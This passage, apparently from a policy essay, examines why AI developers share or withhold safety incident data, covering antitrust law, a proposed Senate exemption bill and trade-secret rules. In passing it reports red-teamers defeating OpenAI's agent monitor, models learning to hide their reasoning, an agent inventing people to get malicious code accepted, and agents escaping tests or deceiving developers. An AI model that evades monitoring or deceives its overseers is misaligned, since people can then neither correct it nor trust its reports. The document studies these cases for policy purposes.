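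On 22 October, after the firings, METR announced that one of its employees and another from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for spotting misbehavior by its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. This shows that OpenAI was willing to let outsiders examine its defenses and publish an account of the results, although the testing may have taken place before the firings.

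### Reasons that developers give

Developers have occasionally explained why they withhold material that would help others study safety. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it decided not to show users the model's raw reasoning. It said in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that it had weighed several factors, including user experience and "competitive advantage". In the same passage, it described hidden reasoning as a valuable opportunity for monitoring models.

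That decision bears on incident data. A transcript that includes the model's reasoning is often the best record of why an agent did something harmful, but it also helps anyone trying to distill the model. A developer can therefore have a competitive reason to publish only a summary of an incident. Anthropic released the transcript from its PyPI attack, so that reason isn't always decisive.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research, partly to protect its competitive position in AI. A current employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that Google's Gemini model was less capable or less safe than competitors' models. The employee said the company had also blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because releasing it might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind said the company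 did not block papers on security vulnerabilities and routinely published them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem.

If the employee was right, the company withheld the Gemini paper to protect its reputation and the ChatGPT paper to avoid a quarrel. Neither decision would have protected technical secrets. But the employee's account is anonymous, covers only two papers, and conflicts with another anonymous account.

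The Forum also plans to develop some safety tools that it will share with others in the field but not with the public, because it considers them too hazardous to release. This reason is plausible for a collection of working jailbreaks, but it would be a weak one for withholding a description of how a company's own monitoring had failed, once the company had fixed it.

### Outside attackers and the companies' own failures

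These cases suggest the hypothesis that developers share data about outside attackers more readily than data about their own models' failures. The table sorts the main cases by subject, recipient and stated reason.

| Case | Subject | Who received it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and threats exchanged through the Forum | Mainly outside attackers | Forum members | Managing risks to security and public safety |
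| Distillation attempts | Outside attackers | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Copies lack the original's safeguards |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's cross-tests | Failures of the other's models | The public | Finding problems that a company's own tests might miss |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Its own failures and risks | The public, with redactions | Its own safety policy |
| OpenAI's six misalignment reports | Its own models' failures | The public | Creating a standard for disclosure |
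| Examples missing from Anthropic's August report | Its own monitoring | METR | Unclear |
| Evidence on Anthropic's research speed | Development | METR | Publication could accelerate other developers |
| Raw reasoning of o1 | Development, and evidence about behavior | Withheld from users | Competitive advantage, among other factors |

The hypothesis fits private exchanges between rivals fairly well. Nearly everything the companies are known to have told each other in confidence concerns attackers, or dangerous abilities that attackers could use. The Forum's records are secret, so members may also have discussed their own mistakes there, but the agreement's categories do little to prompt this.

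Competitive fear poorly explains what the companies publish. Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), and disclosed some serious mistakes. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi (2026), discusses several of them. Anthropic had directly trained a model on misaligned behavior during a production run, and had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. It had also left unrestricted agents running unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

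No attackers were involved in these failures, and rivals could read about all of them. Another developer could check its own training data for the same errors, much as a carmaker could learn from the rounding error behind Pony.ai's crash. Anthropic began publishing such reports voluntarily. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might later impose. Anthropic released it with an internal review and an outside review by METR.

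Developers also routinely publish *system cards*, which accompany new models and describe their test results, including some bad ones. These are a weaker counterexample because a company writes the card for a product launch and chooses which tests to describe. It can admit to minor faults and leave out a damaging one.

Companies have also let an outsider compare their failures. METR says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. One covered a month in February and March 2026. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an automated summary, counts 44 misalignment incidents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If that count is right, four competitors gave one organization records of their own models misbehaving, which is much closer to a data pool than anything the Forum has described. But this was a single exercise, and the companies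 could not read each other's files.

The distinction between information about attackers and information about the companies' own failures therefore predicts what rivals tell each other privately better than it predicts what they disclose overall. More of the cases fit a pattern in which developers seem willing to admit that something went wrong, and sometimes to explain it in detail, but protect information that would help a competitor build a better model. They share information about jailbreaks, warnings about distillation and most descriptions of failures, but withhold research methods and raw reasoning. The main exception is the examples about monitoring that were missing from Anthropic's August report.

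Even where the original hypothesis holds, that doesn't show that competitive fear is the cause. Data about an attacker is easy to share partly because the company is the victim, so a warning does little damage to its reputation and gives plaintiffs less evidence to use against it. The same attacker may also try every developer in turn, which gives each an interest in the others' defenses. And cybersecurity firms have long exchanged this kind of information, so AI developers could borrow their methods. None of these reasons applies to a record of a model's own failure. Fear of lawsuits and embarrassment would produce the same pattern even if the companies didn't compete.

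The evidence also comes disproportionately from Anthropic. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, but none of an equivalent report from Google, Meta or OpenAI. Anthropic looks secretive in METR's redaction notes partly because it let METR see the material. A developer that never shows outsiders its evidence has nothing to redact, so it would look more open than Anthropic in a count of redactions.

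## How antitrust law treats safety exchanges between rivals

Antitrust law gives frontier AI developers another reason to be careful about what they tell each other. It restricts agreements between competitors because rivals that cooperate can harm customers by charging more or putting less effort into their products. American law has no special antitrust rule for AI incidents, so developers' lawyers have to reason from cases in other industries, such as those about engineers' fees, cardboard boxes and chicken.

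### Agreements that courts condemn and agreements that they weigh

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company does not break it by deciding by itself to delay a model or to publish an account of its failures.

It can be hard to tell whether a company is acting alone or under an agreement with a rival. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, gives the example of OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. If OpenAI stopped competing, that might count as acting alone. But the other project would presumably have to accept the assistance, and OpenAI says it would work out the details in case-by-case agreements,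 which section 1 could cover.

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement between competitors *per se*, or outright, mainly agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or territories, or limit output. The plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed, and the defendants can't justify it by its good effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. The plaintiff must first show harm. If the defendants then show a benefit, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved it with less harm. Rule-of-reason cases are slow and expensive, but defendants usually win them.

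Safety concerns may not justify an agreement between rivals under this test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for a particular industry.

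The ruling leaves rivals more room to exchange safety data than to agree to delay their models. If a warning lets a rival fix its model, customers get a better product, and a court can count that as a benefit to competition. The engineers lost because they argued that competition itself was dangerous, and developers defending an agreement to delay would have to argue something similar.

### When exchanging information breaks the law

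Competitors can break section 1 of the Sherman Act by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who told one another, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted a particular customer. The Court later said that such exchanges are not illegal per se, so judges must examine their effects.

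The legal risk of an exchange depends largely on what the recipients could do with the information. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court let an employee sue oil companies that had exchanged details of staff pay. The court considered how recent and specific the data was, and whether it was public. Recent, specific and secret data makes it easier for rivals to match one another's behavior. The risk is also greater in a market with few sellers, and only a handful of companies train frontier models.

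Rivals that share information through a neutral host still face antitrust risk. In September 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collected detailed figures from meat processors and sold them back as reports. Agri Stats did not compete with the processors, and its reports did not name them. The department alleged that the reports were detailed enough for processors to work out whose figures they were reading, and that processors used the reports to raise prices and limit supply. Agri Stats denied wrongdoing, but in May 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case.

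An AI incident pool would carry much less antitrust risk than the Agri Stats reports if it contained only descriptions of failures. Knowing that a rival's agent escaped from a test environment doesn't help a developer set its prices. The risk would grow if members also had to report how many customers used each model, how much computing power they had, or when they planned to release the next version. Someone studying failure rates might reasonably want the customer numbers, just as someone calculating crash rates needs mileage.

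### The guidance that companies lost

For years, companies could consult official guidance on which information exchanges the government was unlikely to challenge. The best-known guidance was a 1996 policy statement on health care by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share federal antitrust enforcement. The statement created a "safety zone", a type of *safe harbor*, for surveys of prices and wages that met certain conditions. Companies in other industries also used those conditions as a rule of thumb.

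To fall within the zone, a survey had to be run by a third party and use data more than three months old. At least five providers had to contribute to each published figure, and none could account for more than 25% of it. The figures had to be combined so that nobody could identify an individual provider's prices or wages.

Suppose six AI developers pooled their counts of failed safeguards under these conditions, contributing 40, 20, 15, 10, 10 and 5 incidents. The largest contributor would account for 40% of the total, and would have to leave out half of its incidents to get down to 25% (20 out of 80). The pool would then be missing data it was meant to collect. A three-month delay would also make a warning about a live attack nearly useless. But the zone was written for prices and wages, which competitors can use to collude, so a pool of technical failures could be lawful without meeting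 these conditions.

The Justice Department withdrew the health care statement in February 2023, calling it too permissive about information sharing, and the FTC followed that July. In December 2024, both agencies withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000. According to Felstead, they said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and didn't reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

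The 2000 guidelines also had safety zones. One covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. Another covered research collaborations if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum would almost certainly have been too large for the first zone, though a smaller group might have qualified for the second. AI developers therefore probably lost more reassurance than actual protection when the guidelines were withdrawn.

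In early 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance on collaboration, and several submissions asked them to address AI safety. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published after a bill on the subject reached Congress in July, noted that the agencies had issued nothing on AI security risks. Antitrust experts were still calling for guidance in mid-November.

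A company can also use the Justice Department's *business review* procedure to ask whether the department intends to challenge a proposed plan. The FTC offers advisory opinions. Just Security objects that both often take months, which is too slow for an urgent warning. This delay is a good reason not to seek a review of every warning, but a single review could cover the rules of a permanent exchange. In 2014, after such a review, the department said it did not intend to challenge a planned platform for sharing information about cyberattacks.

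European law makes a similar distinction. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, which can include exchanges of commercially sensitive information, but it exempts some agreements whose benefits reach consumers. A separate regulation protects joint research by competitors that together hold no more than 25% of the market. Technical cooperation can still break competition law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had used technical meetings to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel.

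Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that companies in Europe have nobody to ask for a waiver. They do have to assess for themselves whether most agreements comply with competition law, though the European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions.

### An attack method, a test score and a delay

Suppose a developer discovers a jailbreak that works on several companies' models and sends it to five rivals. The rivals learn how to protect their products but little about the sender's prices or plans. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and a plaintiff would struggle to show any harm to competition. Customers would clearly benefit from models that are harder to misuse. This kind of exchange carries very little antitrust risk, and it is the main kind the Forum has reported.

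The risk increases if the companies also agree on what to do about an attacker. Each can close a suspicious account after reading a rival's warning. But if they agree that none of them will serve a certain customer, a court might treat that as a group boycott, which can be illegal per se. This may explain the caution that Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, described to Congress. According to Just Security, he said members had been conservative even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

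Suppose two developers exchange safety test scores for unreleased models. The scores are recent, specific and secret, the features that worried the court in *Todd v. Exxon*. They could show a rival how capable the next model is and roughly when it will be ready. A company that learned its competitor was six months behind might delay its own launch, spend less on research or keep its prices high, even if neither company had promised anything.

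The exchange might still pass the rule of reason, because a second team can find dangers that the first one missed. The companies could reduce the risk by sharing only results about a particular danger and keeping them from staff who set prices or release dates. They could also give the scores to an outside evaluator, which would warn the other company only if it found a shared flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025. Felstead suggests they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators. But each company also had a commercial reason to hide its next product, so the choice doesn't show which concern mattered more.

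An agreement to delay release carries the most antitrust risk because the delay itself restricts what customers can buy. A court could see it as a limit on output and hold it illegal per se. Even if the court applied the rule of reason, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* would make it hard to use public safety as a defense.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities, pause work on any model that fails, and notify others so that they can pause work on similar ones. In Felstead's analysis, the antitrust risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and much higher under a formal agreement. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test could still stop another company's work. An effective pause needs firm commitments, a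 way to check compliance and consequences for cheating, all of which would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

The concern that rivals might use cooperation to disguise delay has an American precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the country's biggest carmakers of using a joint program on pollution controls to avoid competing to develop and install them. The companies, which settled without a trial, had presented the program as a way to share useful technology, much as AI developers would present a safety exchange. But the carmakers had an interest in slowing down because the equipment cost them money, whereas an AI developer that delays a model usually loses sales, unless all the leading developers delay together.

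### The exemption for cyber threats

Companies once made the same complaint about sharing information on cyber threats. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some were reluctant to do so because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies said in a joint statement that they did not think antitrust was, or should be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

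The statement told companies how the federal agencies would act, but it did not bind state governments or private plaintiffs. Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It allows private companies, for cybersecurity purposes, to exchange signs of a cyber threat and defensive measures, and to help one another prevent, investigate or reduce such threats, without breaking antitrust law. The Act doesn't protect price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolizing, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans.

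Just Security says that the 2015 Act may have changed little about what was legal but made the law far clearer. A new law for AI could do the same, in which case it would mainly help companies whose lawyers had stopped them from doing something already legal.

The 2015 Act covers some exchanges between AI developers. It clearly covers a warning that hackers are trying to steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a list of the internet addresses the hackers are using. It less clearly covers a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon, because the attacker is misusing the model's answers and may not have compromised any computer system. Coverage is even less clear for a report of an agent that deceives its developer without breaking into anything. Felstead sees some merit in reading the Act to cover safety research, but thinks Congress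 should say so expressly.

The Act is also temporary. It lapsed on 1 October 2025. Congress revived it that November and extended it again in early 2026, to 30 September 2026. Protection after that date depends on a further extension, so the Act is a poor basis for a permanent exchange.

### What S. 5105 would protect

The main proposal for AI is S. 5105, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It contains one antitrust exemption for exchanging information and another for agreeing to delay. The House version, H.R. 9914 (2026), went to the Judiciary Committee.

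The exemptions would apply to any two or more "non-Federal entities", a term the bill takes from the 2015 Act, where it covers private organizations and state and local governments. The exemptions would therefore protect start-ups, universities and evaluators such as METR along with the largest developers. They could exchange information or "assistance", which includes software, hardware, data and staff.

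What they exchange would have to relate to one of six risks:

- A hostile state, or a company it controls, steals, distills or uses a model in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- A model substantially helps someone build or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- A model disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to endanger security, health or safety.
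- A model substantially weakens people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down, for example by deceiving them.
- A model improves itself, or helps to improve AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes.
- A model is open to unauthorized access that could lead to one of these outcomes or that benefits a hostile state.

The fourth risk is especially important for incident sharing because it would cover many cases in which a model misbehaves without an outside attacker, which fit poorly into the categories of the Forum's own agreement. The case of the Mythos 5 agent that invented people to get malicious code accepted might qualify as this risk or as a cyber risk. But the list omits many ordinary harms, so the bill would usually not protect developers that compared cases of chatbots giving bad medical advice.

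The companies would also have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of identifying, testing, preventing or otherwise dealing with such a risk. The bill defines "exclusive" to allow an insubstantial part of the activity to have another purpose. Without this allowance, a plaintiff could challenge almost any exchange, since making a model safer usually also makes it easier to sell.

The bill would protect a recipient only if the recipient used the information for security and had reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. Like the Forum's own limits on use, this clause addresses competitive fear as well as antitrust. But the bill gives the company that shared the data no new right to sue a rival that misuses it, so that company would still have to rely on a contract or trade-secret law.

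The exemption for information exchanges would not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolizing, boycotts, or swapping information about prices or costs. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, presents this list as a strict guardrail on the whole bill. In the bill's text, the list limits only the clause on exchanging information, not the one on agreements to delay. It also omits customer lists and future competitive plans, which are on the 2015 Act's list. The omissions may be deliberate, since developers fighting distillation need to compare suspicious accounts, and a warning about an unreleased model can reveal a company's plans, though those plans are also what rivals would most like to know.

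Before agreeing to a delay, companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, stating the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period. The department would have to keep the notice secret from the public and could use it only to seek an injunction. Customers might therefore never learn that several developers had agreed to delay their next models, or why.

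The exemptions would be an *affirmative defense*, so a company could still be sued and would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and solely for the permitted purpose. It might have to pay lawyers for years and hand over internal documents. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to increase AI security risks overall, even if the companies had meant well.

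### Earlier versions and the defense bill

Delay was part of the proposal from early on. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered a version in June as an amendment to a bill before the House. The table compares the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) with S. 5105.

| | Latta amendment, 18 June | S. 5105, 23 July |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects on delay | Exchanges of information or help to coordinate a delay | Coordination and agreements to delay |
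| Who must receive notice | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division |
| Who may seek an injunction | Either the Attorney General or the FTC | The Attorney General |
| When the government can step in | Either agency finds bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive acts | The companies can't prove their defense, or the conduct is likely to increase AI security risks |

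Latta's version would have let companies discuss a delay, but it was less clear that they could bind themselves to one. It also gave the agencies more control, since a finding by either could remove the protection. S. 5105 moves that power to the courts and gives the FTC no role. Companies would find S. 5105 more reassuring on both points, while someone worried about collusion would probably prefer Latta's June text.

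Schiff and Banks also tried to attach the exemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 13 July they submitted an amendment that followed Latta's approach to delay but required notice only to the Attorney General. The Senate ordered the amendment to "lie on the table" (Congressional Record, 2026), leaving it available for a later vote. Ten days later they introduced S. 5105 as a separate bill. Gold reported in September that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

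### The argument over an exemption

By September the public argument was mostly about slowing AI development. Anthropic had earlier asked for clarity about which safety collaborations the law allows. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that developers would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate how fast they advance. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported slowing down but said his company wouldn't wait for a waiver. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies didn't need one to work together on safety.

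These positions conflict less than they seem to. Amodei was talking about the pace of AI development, where the legal risk is high, while Lehane was talking about safety work in general, much of which carries little legal risk. Altman could also slow OpenAI's development on his own without violating section 1.

Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's and Altman's. Similar statements don't prove an agreement, so the case may be weak. But it shows that companies can be sued after talking about coordination, before any court has decided whether it would be legal.

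The lawyers who want an exemption argue that uncertainty alone deters companies. Felstead points out that a company may avoid a lawful collaboration because of the cost of defending it. Plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal agencies approve. Just Security adds that a researcher who spots a shared flaw may not bother to contact a rival if lawyers must review the idea first. It reports that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers in off-the-record discussions.

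This evidence is plausible but comes largely from people with a stake in the answer. The Just Security article discloses that its writers advised the bill's sponsors on the legislation. Employees may also sincerely repeat a legal explanation that their managers find convenient. The 2014 finding about cybersecurity is more persuasive because it came from the agencies that enforce antitrust law, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much the law deterred sharing.

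The Trump administration was hostile to a broad exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, it described the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their position from new competitors. A joint slowdown could protect the leaders by giving them time to profit from their existing models, but it could also weaken their position if companies outside the agreement used the time to catch up.

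FTC chairman Ferguson said in August that competition among developers of large language models already looked healthy, citing their nearly weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He was more worried about the supply of chips, power and construction. An agreement to delay new models would mean fewer of the releases he regards as good evidence of competition. But he was not discussing warnings about jailbreaks, and his vote to keep the 2000 guidelines suggests that he sees some value in telling companies what they may do.

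Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Anthropic's lead is a good reason to examine its proposal carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the proposal is right, since the leader would also lose sales during a pause.

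On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of a panel of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of them opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the agencies would help. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought it dangerous to let agencies trade competition for other social benefits, because companies could then offer many more such excuses. At least one was open to an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination.

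The panel is weaker evidence against S. 5105 than it first appears. The Chamber asked the experts about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, not about an exemption limited to exchanging incident records. It published their comments anonymously and did not say how many held each view. Still, the experts' preference for guidance makes sense for information exchanges, where the law is already fairly favorable and companies mainly need reassurance. Agencies can also change guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law.

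Guidance would offer less protection to an agreement to delay, because a federal agency can't stop a private plaintiff from arguing that the delay is illegal per se. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection in private suits. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. But Felstead notes that the act excludes agreements to restrict output, and Just Security says the required notification rarely suits quick, informal cooperation.

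If Congress required developers to stop at certain danger thresholds, they wouldn't need an agreement with one another. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, and one of the Chamber's experts, who opposes any exemption, also prefers direct regulation. Public officials would then decide the pace, which answers part of Karpf's objection.

### A real obstacle or a convenient reason

The Forum's exchanges show that antitrust law hasn't stopped developers from sharing safety information. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Just Security goes too far when it says that antitrust fears keep American companies from collaborating against distillation. Bloomberg had already reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information to detect it,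 though the companies may well have been too cautious to plan a joint response.

Antitrust law has probably delayed sharing and limited its scope. The Forum's agreement took 20 months to arrange, though not all of the legal work concerned antitrust. The legal burden may be greater for small developers. None belongs to the Forum, and few can afford months of legal advice before sending a warning.

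Antitrust law explains much less well why a company would withhold an incident from everyone, since a company can publish an account or tell a regulator without any agreement with a rival. Anthropic cited competition, not antitrust, as the reason for its redactions to METR's report. Antitrust also can't easily explain why SpaceXAI is not a member of the Forum, since six of its competitors have joined.

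Antitrust concerns could explain the pattern of sharing about as well as competitive fear could. Developers exchange attack methods, which carry little legal or competitive risk, and say much less to one another about unreleased models, which carry both risks. But antitrust law gives them little reason to withhold the technical details of a failure they have already repaired. Those details reveal nothing about prices and very little about future products, though a rival could learn from them how a company trains or monitors its models. If the Forum's members share few such details, competitive fear, liability and embarrassment are all better explanations than antitrust law.

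A law like S. 5105 would help separate these motives. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, quotes Gandhi and includes a list of supporters in which Google is the only frontier developer. The bill does nothing about lawsuits over harm to users, so companies might still stay silent for fear of those after it passed, but they could no longer put much of the blame on antitrust law.

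Without waiting for Congress, several developers could show that they take the problem seriously by asking the Justice Department to review a plan for exchanging records of their own models' failures. The request would take work and draw attention to those failures, so a company that only wanted an excuse not to share would have little reason to make it.

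## Trade secrets and incident reports to governments

Antitrust law leaves developers fairly free to tell rivals about failures they have already fixed, but trade-secret law gives them a reason not to. A company that carelessly reveals a secret can permanently lose legal protection for it. Developers raise the same worry when governments ask for incident reports, although the new AI reporting laws include provisions to keep those reports confidential.

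### What counts as a trade secret

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 sets a three-part test for trade secrets, and most state laws and a 2016 EU directive set similar ones. The information must not be generally known or easy to work out by legitimate means. It must be valuable because people who could profit from it don't know it. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret. A rival may lawfully discover the same information independently or by studying a product it bought.

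Knowledge of failure can qualify as a trade secret. The official comments on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, give the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. An AI developer that spent months learning that a certain training method makes models deceptive could hold that result as a trade secret.

An incident narrative usually contains both secret and ordinary information. Suppose a developer writes that its agent broke into a supplier's network on a certain day. The supplier already knows this, and a rival can't use it to build a better model. The developer may badly want to keep the event quiet to avoid embarrassment, but that isn't the kind of value the trade secret test requires. An explanation of which training task taught the agent to break in would have a much better claim to protection.

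A prompt that makes a model misbehave is harder to protect as a trade secret. Anyone with access to the model may find the same prompt by chance, and the person who typed it may be a customer with no duty to keep it secret. A developer has a stronger claim if it found the prompt through an expensive automated search of an unreleased model. A large collection of such prompts is also easier to protect than a single one, because a rival would have to do much more work to recreate it.

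Of the four, a private test set probably has the best claim to trade secret protection. It is expensive to write, and a rival could use it to improve its own model. It also loses much of its value if it leaks, because future models may train on the answers. The developer still has to limit access to it, and would lose the claim by posting the questions on a public website.

A developer has a weaker case for calling a model's test score a trade secret once the model is on sale, because competitors can run their own tests and get a similar score. Before release, the score could reveal how far ahead the developer is, but competitors can find that out themselves after the launch.

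A developer that marks an entire incident file as a trade secret is therefore probably claiming too much. It could often tell rivals what happened and how serious it was while withholding the test set and training details. But the cause of the failure, which rivals most need to know, may be in the part of the file with the strongest claim to trade secret protection.

### What a contract can and cannot protect

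A company can share a trade secret without losing it if the recipient agrees to keep it confidential. The agreement itself counts as a reasonable measure to protect the secret. Publishing the secret ends its protection against everyone, and a careless private disclosure can do the same. If a developer emails its test set to five rivals without a confidentiality agreement, the rivals may be free to use it.

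The recipient's promise is harder to enforce once its engineers have read the material. Suppose a rival learns in confidence that rewarding agents for fast work made them hide their errors. Its engineers will avoid that reward even if they return every document. Skipping an experiment leaves no record, so the company that shared the warning has almost no evidence to show a court. The rival can also say it would have discovered the problem anyway.

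Some confidentiality agreements include a *residuals clause*, which lets the recipient use whatever its staff remember without consulting the documents. Others ban any use outside an agreed purpose, as the Frontier Model Forum's rules do. Even a ban like this can't completely stop design knowledge from leaking.

Much of this knowledge may reach rivals anyway when people change jobs. California voids most noncompete agreements. Its courts also reject the *inevitable disclosure* doctrine, which elsewhere sometimes lets an employer block a move merely because the employee would inevitably use its secrets in the new job. A developer in San Francisco may therefore be protecting a secret that will leave with an engineer within a year or two. Although the record is more precise than what an engineer remembers, sharing it would do less additional harm to the developer than its lawyers might expect.

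### When the recipient is a government

A company that gives records to a government worries instead that someone else will request them. The U.S. Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, but Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Confidential commercial information is the broader category, so a record can qualify for the exemption without being a trade secret.

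The Supreme Court made Exemption 4 easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which arose from a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount of food stamps that individual stores redeemed. Lower courts had long required proof that releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is essential.

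After *Argus Leader*, a company's claim of confidentiality is weaker evidence that it fears competitors. An embarrassing account of a failed safeguard could qualify as confidential if the company keeps such accounts private, whether or not a rival could use them. But Congress amended FOIA in 2016 to make agencies show that they reasonably foresee harm from a release. The amendment came too late to apply to the newspaper's request in *Argus Leader*. Courts have since disagreed about what harm counts, and the judge who ruled on Tesla's crash reports still considered competitive harm.

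A government might also want to publish what it receives. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation if it destroys one by disclosing it. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get its pesticides approved. Disclosing data filed between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality, could be a taking that required payment. Disclosing data filed after Congress changed the law to permit disclosure was not a taking, because Monsanto knew the terms and chose to seek approval anyway.

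If the reasoning carries over to AI, legislators could require developers to publish the causes of future incidents as a condition of selling their models. They would have much less freedom to publish reports that companies had already filed under a promise of secrecy. A state that starts with confidential reporting could therefore require publication later, but probably only for new reports.

Developers could cite two later cases in response. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that allowed the state to publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court described *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances and said that selling produce was not a special government benefit. A court would have to decide whether frontier models are more like the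 pesticides in *Monsanto* or the raisins in *Horne*. The pesticides seem closer, since the reason for reporting AI incidents is the danger of the product.

The Court said in a footnote in *Monsanto* that if disclosure reveals a product's harmful side effects and customers stop buying it, the lost profit is not a taking of a trade secret. Only the loss of an advantage over competitors counts. A developer whose published failures drove customers away would therefore have no claim for those lost sales, although it might have one if a rival copied its monitoring system.

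### Reporting rules in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois has also enacted a law that covers incident reporting (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)).

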